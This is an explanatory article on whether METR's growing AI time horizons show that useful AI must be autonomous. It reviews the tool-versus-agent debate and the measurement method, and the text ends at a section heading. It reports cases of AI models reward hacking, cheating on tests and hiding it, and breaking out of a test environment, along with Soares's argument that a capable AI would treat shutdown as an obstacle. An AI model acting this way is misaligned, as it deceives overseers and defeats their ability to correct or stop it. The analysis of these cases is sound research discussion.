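# Whether growing AI task horizons show that usefulness and autonomy are coupled

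## What was claimed about tools, agents and usefulness

Tool AI is a way of building and using artificial intelligence in which the system supplies information or proposals and a person takes every action. Agent AI chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Writers on AI safety have disagreed since about 2011 over whether a very capable system could remain a tool. Some hold that it could, and that it would still be enormously useful. Others hold that usefulness and autonomy are coupled, so that a system useful enough to matter will have to act on its own. For more than a decade, both camps argued from thought experiments and analogies with existing software. Since 2025 they have also argued about a measured trend, the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can finish.

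Driving illustrates the difference between tools and agents. A route planner such as Google Maps compares routes, scores them and shows the best one, which the driver may follow or ignore, or the driver may change the settings. A self-driving car makes the same comparison and then drives. The older literature also uses the term "oracle" for a system that only answers questions, such as whether the motorway or the coast road is quicker. To the driver, an oracle and a route planner look much alike, but writers assumed they differed internally. In most discussions of oracles, the system had goals of its own and its makers had confined it to a question-and-answer channel, while advocates of tools pictured a program with no goals.

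### The exchange of 2012

The idea reached a wider audience in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity recommender GiveWell, posted a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on the forum LessWrong. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Its researchers expected an AGI to have a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes that the system acts to maximise, and they hoped to find one that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from running such a system above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's ablest people had checked the design, and asked why anyone should start from a maximiser.

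In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating, from a fixed data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that scored well, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can build either kind wherever they can separate the two steps, which Karnofsky thought possible for nearly all modern software. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally well list its candidate answers with a score beside each. He tentatively added that intelligence in general seems to consist of listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. A tool has no reason to trick its user, he argued, because nothing in it instructs it to bring P about.

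His claims about tools went beyond safety. He wrote that an AGI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful", perhaps useful enough to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier research redundant. This is the clearest early denial that usefulness requires autonomy.

Karnofsky also answered three objections he had heard in conversation. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and thought that such a program must be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others pointed out that a system has to act in order to gather data. He answered that it can treat its data as fixed and tell its users what more it would need, and that over time people could let it skip particular reviews once experience had shown that those steps worked. His position therefore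 allows supervision to loosen gradually, which matters when interpreting any later evidence. Finally, if rival teams rushed to build agents to gain power, he saw a case for security measures against reckless launches, since people in that much of a hurry would ignore safety theory as well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued earlier that even a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think, including what knowledge to acquire, how to distil its observations, and how to pick one of the possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky went through the proposed tool step by step.

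He began with the search for the best action. No program can score every possible action on a hard problem, so programs take shortcuts, and the resulting plan depends on those shortcuts as well as on P. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A system that could improve on human solutions like these would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which is much more than scoring a list of actions and picking the highest.

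The reporting step troubled Yudkowsky just as much. If a user asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, he argued, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, the user has to trust the prediction because nobody can check it by thinking about it. Requiring reports that people can understand moves the difficulty elsewhere, because a system that chooses its words for their effect on a reader is already acting on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will soon die of it, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

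He also disputed Karnofsky's history of software. Operating systems reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people notice the programs that wait for a person's decision, but that in most other cases human advice costs too much or adds too little.

Yudkowsky concluded that tool AI would need the same specialists as an agent, since the two would be much alike internally, but not that it was the wrong design. He admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. Neither man estimated how much usefulness people lose by keeping the approval step.

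A short LessWrong post, *Tools want to become agents*, extended the argument about search. If a tool is asked for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources at hand, the post argued, those resources include the tool itself. Because the tool is clever and fast, the best plan for almost any goal will include turning it into an agent with that goal. Commenters objected that this would not happen if the tool were told to do some finite task and stop. The reply was that a tool can suggest the plan and then stop, and that the suggestion is the problem. The argument applies to planners whose makers have put few limits on the plans they can propose, but not to a route planner, which can output only routes.

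Karnofsky later changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI, the first issue in his *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had supposed that experts in the field had strong reasons for their lack of concern, probably including the distinction between tools and agents, but getting to know the field persuaded him otherwise. He had changed his mind about the experts, which does not settle whether a tool could be as useful as he had said.

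### Two arguments for agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the fullest case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he kept revising into the 2020s. He makes two independent arguments, that agents will earn more than tools and that they will become more intelligent.

The economic argument is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a human reviewer takes up a share *h* of the time a decision needs, a faster machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. For example, if review takes half the time of each trading decision, a faster algorithm can at most double the speed. The pressure to drop the reviewer grows as machines improve. If the machine and the reviewer each spend 50 seconds on a decision, dropping the reviewer doubles the speed. Once the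 machine needs only 5 seconds, dropping the reviewer makes the process eleven times as fast.

Branwen also argues that reviewers can make the result worse. His example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. Strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders, but later they mostly picked among the engine's suggestions. By his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Both points rest on his view that users want results, as someone who consults a route planner wants to be at the destination and would rather not drive. He grants that regulation, and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once, may slow agents down or stop them in places, but he expects the pressure for them to persist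 everywhere.

The strength of this argument depends on how often the human steps in. Approving each of a thousand quick decisions slows the work severely, but someone who spends twenty minutes checking a week's work adds little delay and can still reject it. Branwen also links to a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

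Branwen's argument about intelligence starts from a simple proof. An agent that declines to act is a tool, so the best agent can always match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. He then argues that being able to choose makes a system learn faster. In active learning, a system requests the examples that would teach it most instead of taking whatever arrives. On a toy problem, this reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that means roughly ten examples instead of a thousand, ignoring constants. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

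However, much of what Branwen counts as action happens inside the machine or before anyone uses it. Alongside running experiments and searching the internet, his list includes attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others. A language model that uses attention and prints an answer for someone to read is still a tool. AlphaGo chose its own moves during training, in a simulated game, and the finished program could have served as an adviser to a human player. Branwen makes a strong case that capable systems make many choices, but a weaker one that they must make them out in the world.

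### Long tasks and wanting

Large language models, which learn by predicting text, seemed at first to support Karnofsky's view, because they answered questions and showed little sign of wanting anything. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the renamed institute, wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) in reply to people who asked when those who had expected AI systems to be agents would revise their view. He observed that the models were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and claimed that this was more or less the same fact as their showing little sign of wanting anything.

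His definition concerns only behaviour. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in would.

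Soares argues that a long task takes place in a world too large and surprising to predict, so obstacles will turn up. A system that drifts to a new target at each obstacle will not reach its original one, so a system that reliably finishes long tasks must keep returning to the same target, which is wanting by definition. He adds, with what he says is even less argument, that the target need not be the one its makers trained it on. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented birth control. For an AI that is good at getting round obstacles and pursues something slightly different from what its makers intended, an attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle.

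Soares called his own post vague and its main point almost tautological, and critics can press him on this. A language model asked for ways to reach X will suggest ways around obstacles, and it will do the same for Y if the user asks about Y next. By Soares's definition, it wanted X and now wants Y. But the user chose both targets, and this is hardly the kind of wanting that leads a machine to resist its owner. Soares's defenders can reply that nobody can write out the plan for a long task in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible surprise. A chess adviser cannot list all its moves before the game, so it has to think again after each reply, and the person who carries its moves to the board contributes very little. But that person could still ask afresh at every step and judge each hour's work by whether it looked sensible. A system trained on such judgments might learn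 to satisfy the judge without caring about the distant result. Neither side could settle by argument whether it would perform as well as a system trained on results.

A later reviewer of Soares's essay accepted the link but denied that it implied doom, and suggested ways to avoid that outcome. An AI might want to act with integrity more than it wants to achieve its other goals. Its wants might be of a kind that never makes treachery attractive. Or people might choose not to build systems that carry out long tasks alone, and keep a human in the loop instead. This last option is Karnofsky's proposal, and how much usefulness it gives up depends on how much of the value a system that only advises can provide.

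### How time horizons became a test

Soares had no measure of long tasks. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced one called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

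The figures seemed to fit the old debate because they measured the ability that Soares had tied to wanting. METR's wording added to this impression. The paper's abstract mentions the implications of "increased autonomy" for dangerous capabilities, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines the horizon by the tasks that a model can complete "autonomously". Yudkowsky and Soares make the connection explicitly on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *Aren’t AIs just tools?* they cite METR's trend and write that longer tasks demand more initiative from the AI. They add that companies are building agents because it makes business sense.

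METR has since rejected part of this reading. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it says that a horizon is not the length of time that an agent can act autonomously. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), made the same point first in a list of limitations, explaining that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50 per cent success rate. He added that a horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more.

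### Three claims and their predictions

The old view that useful AIs must act on their own combines three claims, which need different evidence. The competition claim is that AIs that act on their own are worth more than tools, so the market will move to them. The capability claim is that solving hard problems takes autonomous planning, so a powerful enough tool is already an agent. The wanting claim is that an AI able to finish long tasks will behave as if it wants things and will push past obstacles to get them. The predictions concern task horizons, revenue and granted autonomy, which is how much people let an AI do in practice before someone approves, corrects or redirects it.

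| Claim | Horizons | Granted autonomy | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Lengthen, because buyers pay for finished work | Rises; people drop approvals first where they slow the work most | Moves from products that advise to products that act |
| Capability | Systems that act and revise pull ahead of systems that only propose, and the gap widens with task length | No direct prediction, but tight control should cost performance | Agents earn most of the money from the hardest problems |
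| Wanting | Pushing past obstacles becomes more common as horizons lengthen | Systems take more than people grant | No direct prediction; incidents may put buyers off |

The competition claim would be weaker if firms with access to long-horizon models kept buying short assistance, where a person checks each small piece of help before the next, and paid as much for it as for whole-task delegation, where they hand over a complete job and check only the result. Branwen allows for regulation and fear, which makes the claim hard to refute because its defenders can blame any delay on friction. A fair test needs a market with few legal barriers, and software development is the obvious candidate. Rising autonomy would not prove the claim either, since it could also come from people dropping reviews that had turned out to be unnecessary, as Karnofsky expected.

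The capability claim could be tested by giving one model the same set of long tasks under two conditions. In one, the model acts alone; in the other, it can only make proposals, which a person carries out. If results are as good in the second condition at every task length, the claim is wrong. The horizon trend does not include this comparison. METR runs each model inside software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with the task, and none of the tasks involves a multi-turn exchange with a person. The results therefore measure what a model can do as an agent, but leave open whether a person with a good adviser could do the same, or whether, as Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued, short-horizon systems could supply much of the value.

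The claim about wanting can be tested only if wanting is defined narrowly. If it means only getting around obstacles to reach a target the user set, then every agent that finishes a long task wants something. A testable version would cover only obstacles that people put there on purpose, such as a missing permission, a test that the system is supposed to pass honestly, or an order to stop. If long-horizon models respected these limits as reliably as short-horizon models, that would be evidence against the claim. *If Anyone Builds It* describes cases that favor it. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid the fact. These cases show that models overstep limits, but the claim also requires that they do so more often as their horizons grow. Only a comparison of models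 with different horizons under the same limits could show that.

### Three things called autonomy

People on all sides use the word autonomy for three different things. The first is difficulty, or how hard a task the system can complete unaided, which is what a time horizon measures. The second is running time, or how long the system works before it needs input from a person. Running time can differ from the horizon because agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The third is freedom of action, or what the system may do without asking, including which files it may change, what money it may spend, and whom it may contact.

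An AI's task horizon, its running time without human input and its freedom of action can differ, as an example from METR illustrates. Suppose an AI solves 1,000 unrelated mathematics problems, each of which would take an expert an hour. METR regards this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or many copies of the AI could share the problems. A single copy solving them one at a time might run for days without human input. If it can only write its answers to a file for someone to read, it has no more freedom of action than a route planner.

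## How to measure a time horizon, and how fast horizons have grown

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs the agent on each task several times. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50% or 80%. Plotting models' time horizons against their release dates shows the trend.

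### Tasks and human times

The first version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks that take people from a second to about 30 hours. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and seven are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. The team wrote the other 66 to extend the scale down to models from before 2023. These are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password.

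The longer tasks look more like paid work. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, given only examples of the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run about 30 times as fast. Each task comes with written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result, so the suite can contain only work whose success a program can check.

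To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. For two attempts this is the square root of their product, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours, and one slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Leaving aside the very short tasks, only 286 of the original 558 attempts succeeded. Where too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, report in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that 29% of tasks in the current suite use such estimates.

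These people start each task without prior context, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

### Running the agent and fitting the curve

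METR's staff first adjust the scaffold, the software through which the model acts, on a small practice set. They then run the model six separate times on each task in the main set, limiting its time and the amount of text it may process. They also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the points without doing the work. Keyword searches and language models flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

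METR then fits a logistic curve, the standard tool for predicting an outcome that has only two values. If *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂ *t*

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, and the formula uses its natural logarithm. A higher α means a more able agent, and a higher β means that the agent's odds fall faster as tasks get longer. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds by the same fraction. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, because an agent's results within a family tend to be correlated.

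For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1 and a 50% chance means even odds, so the odds fall by a factor of four between 27 minutes and 289 minutes. Task length doubles about 3.4 times over that range, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. With β at 0.41 and α at 3.31, the formula gives odds of 2.5 to 1 at one hour, a chance of between 71% and 72%, and a chance of 43% at eight hours.

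An agent with a horizon of almost five hours thus fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but completes more than 40% of eight-hour ones. Success rates fall more steeply with task length for some models than for others. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, but Opus 4.5's was about an eleventh as long. Readers who see only the 50% figure will overestimate how far a user could rely on this model.

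The curve is untrustworthy at its ends. For Opus 4.5, it implies a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds and an 11% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month, though the longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

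An agent can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew in advance which tasks it always completed could hand those over with little checking, but the horizon does not help to identify them.

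### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025 and reported that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. The best of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. When the team left out the very short tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend. The team calculated that if this growth continued, horizons would pass one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

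An exponential fitted these data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth might still level off, following an S-shaped curve. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. The values below are 50% horizons with 95% intervals. METR computes the intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time.

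| Model and release | Original suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
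| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | not measured | about 12 h (5.3–66 h) |

With METR's new tasks, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55% and GPT-4's fell 35%, though neither model had changed. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, though METR did not give intervals for these two figures. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not run the three oldest models on the new tasks and used their old values.

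METR attributes most of the shift to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs. It says the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty and that it has no rigid rule for choosing them. The new software mattered less. On identical tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences all fell within the wide confidence intervals.

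In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake concerned regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit's parameters small. If the penalty makes the curve too flat for a model that solves most of the suite, the curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, and the estimated horizon is too long. The table's figures for models up to Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the newest of them are probably somewhat too high.

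By then the strongest models were solving most of the tasks, so METR had few left that could show their limits. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. Even at the fastest pace METR had estimated, one doubling every 89 days, that is more than ten months of progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had forecast in January a best horizon of around 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, though, because the suite has few long tasks and many of the human completion times for them are guesses. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

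METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and gave its 50% horizon only as at least 16 hours, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR published three horizon values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the runs in which the model had cheated, and did not regard them as robust.

When a model already solves nearly all the shorter tasks, a few disputed runs can change its horizon a lot. Opus 4.5's horizon was less than five hours, but it would have been eight if its chance of success on eight-hour tasks had been 50% instead of 43% and the rest of its curve had shifted to match. One more success among the 14 long tasks in the original suite would have raised the success rate on those tasks by seven percentage points. A single task cannot move the horizon to eight hours, because the fit uses every task in the suite.

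### How fewer errors lengthen a horizon

A growing horizon may mean that AIs are learning to plan over longer periods, or only that they make fewer mistakes. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, and that at each step the agent has the same small probability *e* of making a mistake that ruins the whole run. Its probability of completing the task is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which equals one half when *n* = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − *e*)). For small *e*, −ln(1 − *e*) is almost exactly *e*, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/*e* steps.

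An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step lasts 69 steps in half its runs, and one with a 0.5% chance lasts 138. If a task that takes a person twice as long has twice as many steps, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. On that assumption, an agent could go from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by making fatal mistakes about 90 times less often, without learning any step that GPT-4 couldn't take. Repairing mistakes lengthens the horizon as much as avoiding them, so an agent that makes mistakes as often as before but notices and repairs nine in ten has a horizon ten times as long.

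Kwa and colleagues credit the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reliability cannot be the whole explanation. In the simple model, an 80% chance of success allows only 0.22/*e* steps, so the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon at any error rate. The actual ratio is around five, and for Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ in how hard they are for an AI.

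Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the outcome of each attempt depended only on chance and the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% were. Agents therefore often fail because they cannot do something the task requires, and new skills probably account for part of the growth in time horizons.

An agent's time horizon can lengthen because it makes fewer mistakes per step or because it gets better at noticing setbacks and working back to its target. The difference matters for Soares's link between long tasks and wanting things, because he describes the second ability as wanting in the behaviourist sense, while the first requires no more persistence than before. METR's success rates do not show how much each contributes.

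### Checks on the measure

The logistic formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian instead refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks with a curve that could bend but had the same shape for every AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

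To test whether the bent line was an improvement, they divided the suite's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. Their two models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and for some AIs in this range the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval. Growth measured from GPT-4 onward therefore includes a range that AIs could get through quite easily, which affects the trend since 2023 more than comparisons among AIs from 2025 and 2026.

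Nguyen and Fithian's paper does not challenge the exponential trend. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line. They also calculated an ability score for each AI without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, the scores almost matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore describe the growth of ability on this suite correctly even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. METR's researchers had also tried a curve instead of a straight line, with a separate shape for each AI, but it did no better. They had found that giving every AI the same slope improved the predictions, and Nguyen and Fithian used that version for comparison.

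The human times are a second source of error. METR calculates its intervals as if each task's length were exactly known, though it may come from a few attempts or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the horizons, which made the intervals 14% wider. METR also averages only successful human attempts, and people who give up would often have needed longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

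The doubling time is stable because most of these errors affect all tasks alike. If the people METR timed took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that more skilled people may have done METR's harder tasks. The public data cannot test this, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data that would settle it.

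As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the people who timed eight-hour tasks were twice as fast, relative to an average professional, as those who timed one-minute tasks. At the relative speed of the one-minute group, the eight-hour tasks would take 16 hours. There are 8.9 doublings between one minute and eight hours, and the correction would add one more, so a doubling time of seven months would become 6.3 months. If the whole distortion arose between one hour and eight, three doublings would become four and the doubling time over that range would shrink by a quarter. The error could therefore distort the recent trend more than the long-run one, and in this case true growth would be faster than METR reported.

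METR suspects that its times are too long, because the people it hires lack the background that professionals bring to their daily work and so probably take longer. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts lengthens the times further. Which adjustment is appropriate depends on whom the AI is supposed to replace. Counting failed attempts makes sense when comparing an AI with a freelancer who has just arrived. The shorter times suit a company that wants to know whether an agent could take over from an experienced employee, and they would make the horizon much shorter too.

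Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers and that the tasks are contrived. METR had itself listed several ways the tasks differ from real work. A program has to score every task, no task requires dealing with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or make the AI economise on a limited resource.

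In reply to the criticism of its sample, METR says it hired skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This shows that they were competent, which Witkin did not mainly dispute, but not that they were representative. METR has a better answer on realism. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as novelty and a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. These were still tasks that a program could score, and METR acknowledges that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also report lower success on employees' real work at AI companies.

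METR's 2025 comparison across domains tested whether the trend holds outside software. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed in length. On questions about videos, the time a person needed was a weak predictor of whether an AI would succeed, and METR doubted that a horizon was a sound measure there. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that found the same weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time does not predict success, the curve relating the two is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% means very little. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of task. The figure cited as "the" time horizon of a model is for self-contained technical work, mostly programming.

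The shortage of long tasks is the most serious statistical problem in measuring recent models. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the other 26. Measuring them all would be expensive, since four attempts at each would take almost 1,000 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for every human attempt in the original paper. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows how hard tasks longer than 30 hours will be for AIs. Difficulty might stop rising with length, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or start rising faster, and a fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal either change. METR acknowledged in January that its suite was nearly exhausted and said it was working on harder tests.

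### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR published the results of that work on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would make horizons ten times as long each year. That is about 110 days, between METR's January figures of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. The new figure is therefore consistent with the faster pace of recent years and does not suggest further acceleration. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, the update also covers tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

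A small change in doubling time shifts a forecast considerably. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 was 3.8 doublings short of one working month. Models would reach that horizon in spring 2028 if horizons doubled every seven months, the original pace, but in spring 2027 if they doubled every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had expected late 2028 at the earliest. Both dates depend on the 12-hour estimate, which is uncertain, and starting from either end of its interval would move the forecast for the faster pace by several months or more.

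The update also includes more open-ended tasks, which a program can't grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI capabilities and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, but that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than what the staff would want to use. The models had clearly improved, but even their best designs seem to have been close to useful at most.

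One explanation for the gap is how models are trained. Developers have made much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because success is hard to define and may take months to judge. METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, so they came from the kind of technical work where this training is most effective.

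The same restriction limits what horizons can add to the argument about human approval. When a task is scored automatically, nobody needs to read the result to find out whether it is right. Human checking adds the most where the criteria are vague, and the original suite left such tasks out. Rising horizons are therefore good evidence that AIs can finish long, checkable tasks alone, but weaker evidence about work in which a person has to decide what counts as a good result.

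Nobody can yet tell how much faster models improve on checkable tasks than on others. Horizons are measured in time, so their growth can be calculated, but results on the other tasks are only ranked "below the bar" or "above the bar". Moving from below to above the bar in a year could be slower or faster progress than a tenfold increase in horizon. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said that understanding would require much more work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

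## How to check a time horizon against real work

METR measures time horizons on tasks that researchers prepared for a test. To find out how well a time horizon predicts success in a workplace, a company can take the jobs its staff give to agents, estimate how long each would take a person, and count how many the agents finish unaided. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published such figures from work inside their own companies. The success rates are much lower than METR's trend would suggest for jobs of the same length, and people who follow the trend disagree about why.

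### How a job differs from a test task

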